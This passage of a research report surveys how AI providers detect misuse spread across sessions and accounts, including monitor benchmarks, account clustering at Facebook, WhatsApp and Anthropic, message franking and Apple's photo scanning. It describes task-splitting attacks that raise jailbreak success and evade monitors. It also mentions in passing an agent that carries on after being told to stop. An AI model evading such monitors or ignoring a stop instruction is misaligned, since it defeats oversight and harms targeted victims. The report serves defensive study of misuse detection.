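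Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) ran one of the early tests of memory in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote hard biology questions that well-guarded models refuse, and had a program break each one into harmless-looking parts. The detector had to distinguish these parts from parts of similar questions that models answer freely. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

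Judging one prompt at a time, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples of the same kind of attack. The researchers then gave the detector a memory that held up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, drawn from a history of 10 to 400. With that memory, the trained Llama Guard improved only to 0.79, but a larger general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Memory apparently helps most when the model is capable enough to work out how the prompts fit together.

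Even with the memory, only 13 to 19 per cent of alarms were correct at settings that caught 90 per cent of the harmful cases. The test also assumed that each attacker kept a single account. The researchers argued that switching accounts takes attackers time and money, and that providers could increase both by checking identities or payments more strictly.

Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor, which rereads the conversation at each new message and judges the tasks together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups, some based on this idea, on about 6,200 transcripts. Their own monitors, which judge the agent's actions as well as the messages people send it, reached an AUC of 0.95 on tasks a user had split into innocent-looking steps.

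That is a strong result, but it doesn't show when the alarm came, so Pramod and colleagues also checked whether each monitor's first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. An alarm on the first innocent message would be a nuisance, and one raised after the agent has sent off stolen data is of limited use. Every monitor did poorly by this measure on the split-up tasks. Each transcript was also a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't cover an attacker who opens a new session, let alone a new account.

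Isak and Dressman tested separate sessions, but all under one user ID. Their detector, Magnet, checks each session against a list of the components an attack needs, so repeats and innocent sessions don't change the user's total.

Magnet was compared with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same underlying model for all three. A detector that judged each session alone caught only 44.6 per cent of attacks, though 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72 per cent, and Magnet caught 75 per cent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions, and little from the choice of method.

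The models' own refusals were also less effective when a task was split across sessions. Across nine models, attempts to obtain a phishing kit or a firebomb succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, and 37.4 per cent when each part went to a fresh session. The effect varied a lot between models, and a few showed no clear increase.

Isak and Dressman studied only those two harms, and Magnet can detect only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. The innocent material came partly from public ChatGPT conversations, which probably involve fewer security testers than conversations on a business service would.

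A detector can catch more attacks by reading a selection of the log than by reading all of it. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and gave them to three detectors. The first judged each session alone, the second read the full log of all sessions, and the third read only the 50 or so most informative items. In a harder version of the test, which disguised many of the sessions as authorised work, the first caught 14 attacks, the second 13 and the third 19.

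The full-log detector had the most information but did no better than the single-session detector, which had the least. The model seems to have overlooked the few suspicious sessions among the many ordinary ones, even though the longest log took up only 15 per cent of what it could read at once. In six cases the single-session detector caught an attack that the full-log detector missed, and in five cases it was the other way round. The short-memory detector also did best on innocent scenarios designed to look suspicious, with false alarms on 3 of 14, against 7 for the full log and 9 for single sessions.

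These are small numbers from synthetic data and one family of models, and Azarafrooz calls them directional. The test also grouped each attack's sessions before giving them to the detector, so it did not measure whether the detector could identify which sessions belonged together.

### Detectors that compare accounts

Only two of these experiments spread an attack over several accounts and left the detector to find those accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) did so with hacking tasks from security competitions. The attacker split each task among agents under different accounts, and the researchers hid the resulting conversations in ordinary coding and web traffic.

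The detector first uses an ordinary monitor to score how suspicious each request is. It then turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the request to a cluster of similar ones from all other users. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, or a new request looks suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious items in the cluster together and decides whether they form an attack. Only a small share of requests reach the language model, so about 99 per cent of traffic is hardly delayed.

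The researchers compared this with the same monitor without memory. An attack counted as caught if the system blocked any harmful request in it.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Detector | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Comparing accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
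| 100 | Comparing accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The gain is modest, at roughly 6 to 12 percentage points. The detector also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier, which matters if the aim is to stop a break-in and not just to ban the attacker afterwards. The memoryless monitor did much better than one might expect of a system that sees only fragments, because an attack with many steps gives it many chances to detect something.

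Base rates are a problem here too. A service with a million conversations a day would wrongly block 14,700 of them if it blocked 1.47 per cent of innocent conversations. Both detectors also caught fewer attacks as the share of innocent traffic grew, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, but when six people spent two months trying to get past the detector, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same trick across accounts.

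Khilar studied a different kind of campaign, in which many accounts copy a model by collecting its answers. Khilar assumed that the provider could learn nothing from network addresses, payments or devices, and had only the text of the requests. Khilar planted 50 copying accounts in real chat traffic, each no busier than a typical user, and developed detectors on about a million messages. The final test used 17 later weeks of traffic that were not used in the design.

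Detectors that judged each account alone caught essentially nothing, while those that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When one of these group detectors raised an alarm during development, at least 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged less than a third of the campaign's accounts.

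In those weeks, however, the copying accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of all accounts in each test, whereas 50 attackers on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05 per cent. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5 per cent or less, no detector both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms down. The requests still contained enough evidence, at least in the larger populations Khilar pooled from different weeks, but the detector could no longer pick out the right accounts to compare. Given 30 per cent of the guilty accounts, it could find nearly all the others, although that test assumed the campaign's size was known. Outside clues such as a shared payment card could therefore make reading the content far more productive by identifying the first few accounts.

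This method may be unable to detect some campaigns reliably. Khilar shows that if some honest group of customers behaves exactly as the campaign does in 20 per cent of weeks, a detector with false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks can catch the campaign at most 5 per cent of the time. That ceiling is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of weeks with such a group. This limit could apply to the relays described earlier, because they pass on real customers' questions, though Khilar didn't test any. The method can also mistake honest testing for copying. When Khilar simulated an innocent team running a standard maths test from a few accounts, the team set off one of the detectors about as often as copying did.

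Both of these detectors need access to content from every customer at once. Tenant isolation doesn't prevent that, but zero data retention (ZDR) is an obstacle, because the detector that Brown and colleagues built stores suspicious conversations to compare with later ones.

### Would a better classifier be enough?

One could argue that providers should build a classifier good enough to recognise harm in a single request, instead of keeping records of past requests. This would suit customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because such a classifier can run while the model is answering and store nothing.

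Classifiers are improving quickly. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the model's activations, its internal state as it processes each word. The classifier detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in agents' work, compared with 72.7 per cent for a language model that read only the text. It slowed the service by 0.6 per cent. Most of the published misuse cases contained something openly harmful, so a classifier like this might have caught many of them much sooner.

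The worked example also partly supports this argument. If the classifier flags 10 per cent of campaign requests instead of 3 per cent, a provider that judges accounts alone and requires three flags catches 81 campaigns instead of 7. But it still has 3,100 false alarms, compared with 46 for a provider that can link accounts. In this example, the main benefit of linking accounts is that fewer innocent customers are flagged, while a better classifier mostly helps the provider catch more campaigns.

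To work without memory, the classifier would need a very low rate of false flags. If the provider acted on every flag, false alarms would outnumber the example's 100 campaigns once the classifier wrongly flagged more than one in two million of the 200 million innocent requests. Alfano and colleagues measured their 93.1 per cent at a setting that allowed alarms on up to one innocent agent run in 20. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but would catch less. Their classifier also has some memory, because it carries information forward from earlier in the same run.

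The more basic difficulty is that some requests contain nothing harmful. If an attacker and an honest web designer ask for the same login page in the same words, no classifier can tell from the request alone which one is the attacker.

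## Finding accounts that act together

The account that asks for an innocent-looking login page may use the same payment card as the account that writes the emails. Social networks and messaging services have looked for such links for more than a decade, because a fake account often looks legitimate on its own. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) summarises how LinkedIn does this. LinkedIn's software groups accounts that share some characteristic, then scores each group as benign or malicious.

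The scoring is necessary because a link between accounts suggests only that one person or organisation controls them. A design agency, for example, may pay for 30 legitimate accounts with one card.

### What links accounts

The simplest links between accounts are shared payment cards, phone numbers, browser cookies, device details and network addresses. The rarer a shared trait is, the stronger the evidence that two accounts are connected. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, which make about five billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million shares a payment card, perhaps because a bookkeeper pays for several clients, 5,000 unrelated pairs will match. If one unrelated pair in 100 shares a network, and the two coincidences are independent, only 50 unrelated pairs will match on both. The real number would be higher, because people who share a card often share an office or a home.

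Timing can also link accounts. Attackers often rent machines for limited periods and promise their customers a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline, so their accounts tend to act in bursts.

A provider can also draw a graph that links each account to the things it acts on or connects from. Accounts linked to many of the same pages or addresses may have a common owner. This analysis doesn't need incriminating content. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that identified accounts run by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even when the accounts had posted nothing malicious.

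Finally, a provider can group accounts by what they write, using embeddings like those in the detector that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built. This is the only one of these methods that always requires access to content.

### Facebook's SynchroTrap

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that ran at Facebook and Instagram and combined timing with shared addresses and targets. It reduces every action to a user, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker can't easily vary. The constraint is the network address for photo uploads, and for fake followers it is the Instagram account that the attacker's customer wants to promote.

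Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set period of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap then compares the actions A of users i and j over a week, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ|

The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of actions across both accounts, counting each matched pair once. If two accounts each upload ten photos from one address and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. Two colleagues on an office network who each upload ten photos, with only one match, would score 1/19, or about 0.05.

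SynchroTrap connects every pair of accounts whose similarity passes a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Two accounts can be in the same cluster without resembling each other if both resemble a third. Facebook kept its thresholds confidential. It also discarded small clusters, because its security team had found that nearly all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious.

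Cao and colleagues studied the results for August 2013, and Facebook's security staff checked random samples of the accounts.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Sampled accounts confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

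SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts in a month. Facebook could compare it with its existing detectors for page likes, Instagram follows and logins, and those detectors had missed about 87 per cent of the accounts SynchroTrap found there.

Nobody knows how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed, but its 200-account minimum guarantees that it missed small ones. That minimum would have excluded the Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 accounts, though not the largest copying campaigns Anthropic reported.

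Attackers can also spread their actions over more addresses or more time. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from an attacker with unlimited accounts, and they prove an upper bound on how many accounts can act on one constraint undetected. The bound is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in a detection period. A week has 168 one-hour windows, which gives a bound of about 10⁴⁹ accounts, too high to offer any practical protection. The true limit may be far lower, but the more convincing defence is that attackers must pay for additional addresses and lose customers through delays.

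### WhatsApp's detection without message content

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, yet it still bans large numbers of accounts. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company detects bulk messaging from the way accounts register and behave.

Every WhatsApp account needs a phone number, and SIM cards are hard to buy in bulk. At registration, WhatsApp's software checks whether somebody has recently abused a similar number and whether the network has a suspicious history. About 20 per cent of bans happened at this stage, before the accounts had sent anything.

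After registration, the software tracks the account's rate of activity. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive, and WhatsApp bans it automatically. A new account that messages dozens of strangers is harder to judge, because its owner may be announcing a new number, so the software also factors in how suspicious the registration looked. It also checks whether the "typing" notice appears before messages, since crude spamming programs often don't show one.

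In 2019, WhatsApp was banning more than two million accounts a month, out of 1.5 billion monthly users, and over 75 per cent of the banned accounts had no recent user report against them. The latest worldwide figure, from the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*, covers the first half of 2025 and counts only accounts linked to scams, so it doesn't show whether total bans have risen or fallen since 2019. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives a newer figure of 10.9 million accounts tied to scam centres in 2025, but this covers Facebook and Instagram, not WhatsApp.

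WhatsApp's success is encouraging for AI providers that can't read content, but bulk messaging is unusually easy to detect because the high volume is itself the abuse. A person can misuse an AI agent with only a handful of requests.

### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic can compare content directly. Its tool Clio, renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, groups conversations by meaning while limiting what staff can see.

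In Clio, a system described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), a small Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them into clusters of similar requests. A larger Claude model writes a title and description for each cluster, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Clio also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, a rule that Anthropic has kept in the renamed version. Most analysts see only the remaining descriptions.

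In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of their summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost roughly $49.

These protections don't provide a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, and a deliberate attack can defeat them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, ran Clio on their own computers and showed that an attacker who added conversations to its input could make its descriptions reveal another user's medical details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring countermeasures. It later commissioned an outside audit that failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit hadn't considered this kind of attacker.

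Anthropic looks for abuse with a different version of Clio from the one it uses for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* confirms that this version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Minimum cluster sizes protect small groups of innocent users, but they would also hide a campaign run from three accounts. Because the two versions differ, customers judging Clio's privacy should not rely on the test results for the research version.

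This version exposed a network of automated accounts in September 2024. The accounts used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024). McCain told Platformer (*How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*) that writing keywords for one's own blog is fine, but doing it across "tons of accounts" for free is abuse. Clio also found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the suspicious cluster and investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them.

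Clio sorted artificial conversations into the correct one of 20 broad topics 94 per cent of the time. For artificial conversations about harmful subjects, which had 18 topics, the figure was 84 per cent. Both figures measure sorting by topic, and Anthropic hasn't published the share of coordinated campaigns that Clio finds.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case of misuse. It would probably also miss the imagined phishing pair, because it would put the login page in a cluster about web design and the emails in one about business writing. Clio also excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

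### What ban totals leave out

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026). It reported banning 11.4 million from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, July 2026).

Neither report gives the number of people behind the accounts or breaks the total down by reason, so it's unclear how many bans came from linking accounts and how many from what one user typed. A reseller with 5,000 fraudulent accounts adds 5,000 to the total, while the consultant who built Mali's phone-interception system adds one. The increase might reflect more abuse, better detection or a single wave of automated sign-ups.

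The three copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts in total, equal to 0.2 per cent of the bans in the first half of the year, so the campaigns that attract the most attention appear to account for few of the bans.

### When honest agents act in step

SynchroTrap worked because people on social networks rarely do the same thing at the same time for a week. Honest AI agents often do.

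Suppose a software company sells an invoice-checking agent to 300 small businesses, each with its own account at the model provider. The agents run on the software company's servers, and at nine every weekday each sends one request with the same instructions but a different invoice. In a week, each account makes five requests, all of which match those of every other account. The similarity between any two accounts is therefore 5 / (5 + 5 − 5), or 1, the highest possible score, and the group exceeds Facebook's 200-account minimum.

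This could sharply increase false alarms. Suppose a provider examines a million groups of accounts, of which 1,000 are campaigns, and 80 per cent of the campaigns act in close synchrony. If one innocent group in 10,000 does the same, the provider gets 800 real alarms and about 100 false ones. If one in 20 does, the number of false alarms rises to about 50,000. These rates are invented, since no provider has published how often honest agents act together.

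Several of WhatsApp's signals also transfer poorly. Speed and signs of automation reveal a spammer on a service built for people typing on phones, but customers buy agents because they are fast and automatic. Identical prompts, which exposed the role-play network, are also common among customers who use the same template. A provider could remove the template text and compare what is left to distinguish the 300 invoice checkers from 300 accounts that all ask about the same narrow skill.

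A shared network address is also a less reliable sign that accounts are acting together. A proxy passes on somebody else's traffic, so the provider sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. An attacker can buy a different address for each account, and thousands of honest agents may share the addresses of one cloud company. Even in 2013, the addresses that Cao and colleagues traced to malicious accounts included those of proxies, public access points and Amazon's cloud.

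A provider may correctly link a reseller's accounts and still misunderstand whose requests they carry. One pool of accounts carried requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking its accounts identified the reseller but not which company had sent each request. To tell the companies apart, the provider needs end-user identifiers, which label the reseller's own customers, but a dishonest reseller has little reason to supply accurate ones.

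Shared targets may be the most promising way to link accounts that use agents. The phishing accounts have different tasks but target the same bank, so a graph joining accounts to the organisations they mention would connect them. For a large bank, the graph would also include thousands of honest web designers and copywriters. For a small credit union, there might be only a few accounts to check, particularly if two of them had also signed up in the same hour. But to find the target's name, the provider would usually have to read a prompt or the agent's instructions to a tool.

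### Accounts banned by association

A detector can be right about nearly every account and still harm many people. If Facebook's samples were representative, SynchroTrap wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts in August 2013, nearly all of them for following people on Instagram or liking pages.

Many of the correctly flagged accounts also had innocent owners. Among the app-install accounts that Facebook's staff reviewed, attackers had taken over about 64 per cent through malware or by tricking the owner. Facebook therefore sent the accounts CAPTCHA tests or text-message checks instead of banning them, and cancelled only actions that matched those of the other accounts in the cluster. This leniency allowed some accounts to be misused again. In each activity, SynchroTrap caught between 5 and 15 per cent of the accounts a second time.

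AI providers have similar options. A provider that suspects a key was stolen can cancel it without banning the tenant. Before launching Claude's ability to operate a computer, Anthropic built a way to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Anthropic also wrote in 2024 that it did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's clusters alone.

Banned users can appeal. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of those appealed. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more generously. The total number of wrongful bans is unknown for both periods, because some innocent users will have given up or opened another account instead of appealing.

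An episode at WhatsApp in August 2026 shows what this is like for users. WhatsApp blocked a number of accounts for up to 24 hours with a notice that it was checking their "account activity and device info", according to The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026). One user complained that the appeal page showed only a generic message, and another depended on WhatsApp for work. The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying, "Sometimes we get this wrong." Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) reported that WhatsApp didn't disclose what triggered the reviews, so it isn't clear that account linking was the cause.

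Someone banned because of a link to another account can't rebut that link unless they know about it. A freelancer who shares a network with a scammer, for example, would need to know that the network was the problem. But if the provider explains this, it may reveal something about another customer and teach attackers which trace to change next time. Under ZDR, the provider also can't reread the freelancer's requests to check that they were innocent. The freelancer could submit their own records, but the provider couldn't confirm that they were complete.

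### Which signals survive

Zero data retention (ZDR) preserves most of the evidence for linking accounts but removes the stored text that a provider would use to decide whether a linked group is harmful. If the provider can't read customer content at all, it also can't compare targets or content across accounts, unless a detector runs in an environment the provider can't see into.

The table applies when the provider still handles sign-up, billing and network connections. It shows what each arrangement permits, though a particular contract may be stricter.

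| Signal | Under ZDR | Under full provider blindness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and sign-up details | Survive | Survive |
| Network addresses and device traces | Survive, though proxies can disguise them | Survive, though proxies can disguise them |
| Timing and volume of requests | Survive | Survive |
| Classifier results | Survive at Anthropic, which keeps them | Survive only if a sealed or customer-run detector passes them on |
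| Targets named in requests | Readable on arrival, but lost afterwards unless the contract lets the provider keep a record | Lost to the provider |
| Similarity of content across accounts | Lost unless the contract lets the provider keep embeddings or summaries | Lost to the provider |
| Full text for a human reviewer | Lost, except for flagged material that the provider may keep | Lost to the provider |
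| Tips from other companies or the public | Survive, but the provider can't check them against old requests | Survive, but the provider can check them only against metadata |

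## User reports and on-device scanning in encrypted messaging

WhatsApp can catch a bulk spammer by behaviour, but a single threat or abusive photograph looks like ordinary traffic, and end-to-end encryption stops the company from reading it. An encrypted service can still find out about harmful content if the recipient reports it, or if software on the phone checks it before the phone encrypts or uploads it. Governments, companies and cryptographers have argued for years about the second method, called client-side scanning. An AI provider that gives up access to its customers' content faces some of the same choices.

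### How a recipient proves what somebody sent

A report is useful only if the service can believe it. If someone reports a death threat from a former partner, a service that can't read messages has no copy of its own to check. When Facebook added encrypted chats to Messenger in 2016, it addressed this problem with a technique called message franking, which lets a recipient prove what the sender wrote while the service learns nothing about unreported messages.

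Franking relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short string that software computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone who has the text and the key can recompute the string. The string alone doesn't reveal the text, and in practice nobody can find a second text and key that produce the same string.

The sender's app picks a new random key n for each message m and computes

T = MAC(n, m)

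The app encrypts the message and the key together and attaches T outside the encryption. The service can't read the message, but it can confirm that it carried T. Using a secret key K of its own, it computes

R = MAC(K, T, sender, recipient, time)

and passes everything on. The recipient's app decrypts the message, recomputes T and rejects the message if the result differs, so a sender can't escape later reports by attaching a false code. To report the message, the recipient sends the service m, n, T and R. If the service recomputes both codes and they match, it knows that this sender sent exactly these words to this person at this time. The recipient's phone stores the codes, so the service has to keep only K.

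Reporting systems for encrypted messages are easy to get wrong. In 2018 Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Woodage showed that a sender could make an abusive picture appear on the recipient's phone while a harmless one appeared in the report to Facebook. Facebook's attachment encryption allowed one file to open as two different pictures under two keys. Facebook changed its system after the researchers pointed out the flaw.

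### Which methods services find useful

The public argument over encryption understates the importance of user reports. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) analysed survey answers given in spring 2021 by 13 people at 11 companies and organisations, covering services including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram's messaging. All 13 services used reports from users or outsiders. Nine used metadata, and nine scanned content automatically.

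Pfefferkorn also asked which of these three methods was most useful for detecting each of 12 types of abuse. The table shows how many respondents chose each method for six of those types. The rows add up to less than 13 because some respondents didn't choose a method.

| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
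| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |

User reports ranked first for nine of the 12 types and tied for first for two more. The exception was child abuse images. Respondents weren't asked why, but services can match such images against lists of known ones, and people who trade them are unlikely to report each other.

The survey's result is uncertain for phishing and malware, the abuses closest to the misuse of agents. Of the nine respondents whose services scanned content, four chose scanning as the most useful method against them and two chose user reports, so one or two different answers could erase or reverse that lead. The survey also measured opinions instead of detection rates, didn't define "most useful", and drew heavily on the professional contacts of Pfefferkorn and a supervisor.

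Pfefferkorn concluded that encryption would harm the detection of child abuse images most, followed by phishing, malware and grooming, and might make little difference to other abuse. A service whose main problem is harassment may therefore lose little of its ability to detect abuse, because the person who receives it usually objects and can report it.

### Who would report a harmful agent session

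When a criminal directs an agent, usually only the criminal reads the session. In the imagined phishing case, the bank's staff receive an email asking them to log in again, but they never see the prompts that produced it. They may not suspect that a model wrote the email, and even if they do, they can't tell which provider's model or which account was used.

The bank could send the email to several AI providers and ask them to look for its author. A provider that had kept its outputs could search them, but one that had deleted them under zero data retention (ZDR) could not. The second provider could keep a message authentication code (MAC) of every output, but the code would no longer match if even one word of the email had been changed. A fingerprint that still matched after small edits would work better, but it would also reveal something about the content, which the customer may have paid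 to keep secret.

Some victims have even less to report. A company may never notice that an agent has copied its files, or may find out weeks later from a ransom note.

User reports remain useful when an honest customer has seen the session's records. For example, a user whose agent carries on after being told to stop has good reason to report it, as does a bank that finds an intruder using its key.

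Franking could nevertheless help AI customers in a different way, by letting them prove their innocence. A provider could compute a code for every exchange,

R = MAC(K, account, request number, time, prompt, response)

and send it to the customer along with the answer. Suppose the provider later suspects a freelancer whose account shares a network with a scammer's. The freelancer could hand over the old requests with their codes, and the provider could confirm that they were genuine. The request numbers would show whether any were missing, as long as the provider had kept a count. This would be compatible with ZDR, because the provider would store only its key and the count.

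The customer would still decide whether to disclose anything. A guilty customer would refuse, but a law firm protecting a client might refuse too, so the provider couldn't treat a refusal as proof of misuse.

### Apple's plan to check photos

Client-side scanning doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, for known child abuse images. Apple wanted to find people who stored many such images without learning anything about other people's photos.

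The check starts with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that usually stays the same after a picture is resized or slightly edited. Apple's version, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to compute a 96-bit fingerprint of each photo. Child-protection groups such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) would supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple promised to use only fingerprints that at least two groups, under different governments, had submitted.

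The next step is private matching. Apple scrambles the list with a secret key before sending it to phones, because offenders could test their pictures against a readable list. For each photo, the phone looks up one scrambled entry and combines it with the photo's fingerprint to make an encryption key. It uses this key to seal a "safety voucher" that contains a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple's server can work out the same key, and so open the voucher, only if the photo's fingerprint is on the list. The phone receives no indication of whether a photo matched.

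A matching voucher has a second lock inside. One key opens the second lock on all of an account's vouchers, but Apple doesn't have it. Each voucher carries only a share of the key, and the server needs about 30 shares from matching photos to rebuild it. This technique, threshold secret sharing, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For a threshold of 30, the phone hides the key s as the starting value of a curve with 29 random coefficients:

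f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

Each share is one point on the curve. Thirty points determine the whole curve, including s. With only 29 points, every possible value of s has a curve that passes through all of them, so the server learns nothing about the key.

With a threshold of two and a key of 7, for example, the curve might be the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, which gives shares of 10 at x = 1 and 13 at x = 2. Somebody with both shares can draw the line and read off the key at x = 0, but somebody with only one can draw a line through it to any value there. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no information about even the key's size.

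Phones would also send occasional dummy matches so that Apple could not count the real ones until an account passed the threshold. Apple could then open the matching vouchers, run a second fingerprint check and show the low-resolution copies to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirmed the match, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash had produced three false matches in 100 million photos. Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it set the threshold at 30 matches. If false matches are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution described earlier, and a person would need about 5.7 million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

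But photos aren't independent. Parents often take dozens of nearly identical pictures, and a perceptual hash is designed to give similar pictures the same fingerprint. If one of them matches by accident, many of the others may match too. The threshold would then protect the family very little, and they would rely mostly on the second fingerprint check and the human reviewer.

### Why Apple dropped it

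Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted NeuralHash from existing Apple software and published a way to run it. Other researchers soon produced a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog. Dwyer, of the software company Roboflow, then searched ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million pictures, and found two pairs of different pictures whose fingerprints matched by accident.

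Two accidental collisions among roughly a trillion possible pairs are consistent with Apple's error rate. The deliberate collisions are more worrying, because an attacker could in principle send someone 30 innocent-looking pictures that all match the list, though the attacker would also need to know a fingerprint on it. Apple replied that the published version wasn't the final one, and that its server would run a second, secret fingerprint check to catch doctored images.

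Apple put the plan on hold a few weeks after announcing it, following what Pfefferkorn described as an outcry among advocates for privacy, security and human rights. It cancelled the plan in December 2022. In a letter to a child-safety group the next year, Apple gave reasons that would apply even if NeuralHash never made a mistake: scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves, and searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance of other types.

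### The case against scanning on the device

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had made both arguments at length in *Bugs in our Pockets*. The 14 computer scientists and security experts concluded that even with some of the best people in the field, Apple had not produced a safe and effective system.

Their main objection is that a scanner built for one purpose can easily serve another. Once every phone has software that compares pictures with a list, a government can demand that the company add pictures of a protest to it. An update could extend the scan to text, or to files the user never meant to share. They cite Green Dam, a program that China introduced for new PCs in 2009 and advertised as a pornography filter. It also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

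Users would find such a change hard to detect because the list has to be secret. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in many countries, so the public can't inspect the originals to check what the fingerprints represent. A dishonest insider could alter a real abuse image until it had the same fingerprint as a picture of a political rival. An auditor of the list would see only abuse images, but phones would also report the picture of the rival.

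Abelson and colleagues also warned that the scanner gives attackers a new way to break into the phone. A bug in Green Dam let any website take control of a visitor's PC. Criminals could also try to take over the update server for a scanner on everyone's phone, as French and Dutch police did to gain access to EncroChat, a chat app used by drug dealers.

These dangers don't apply equally to every design. Green Dam was a state's own censorship tool, so we can infer little from it about how a company like Apple would respond to government pressure. Abelson and colleagues accepted that Apple's scanner would have had less access to the phone than Green Dam had to the PC, which makes a similar takeover much less likely. But they showed that Apple's cryptography protects users' content only if it isn't on the list, and deciding what goes on the list is political.

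### The case for it

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, defended client-side scanning against this kind of criticism. Both were senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm, one of the institutions that critics fear would misuse scanning. They saw no reason why services couldn't scan safely in many situations, but accepted that more research was necessary.

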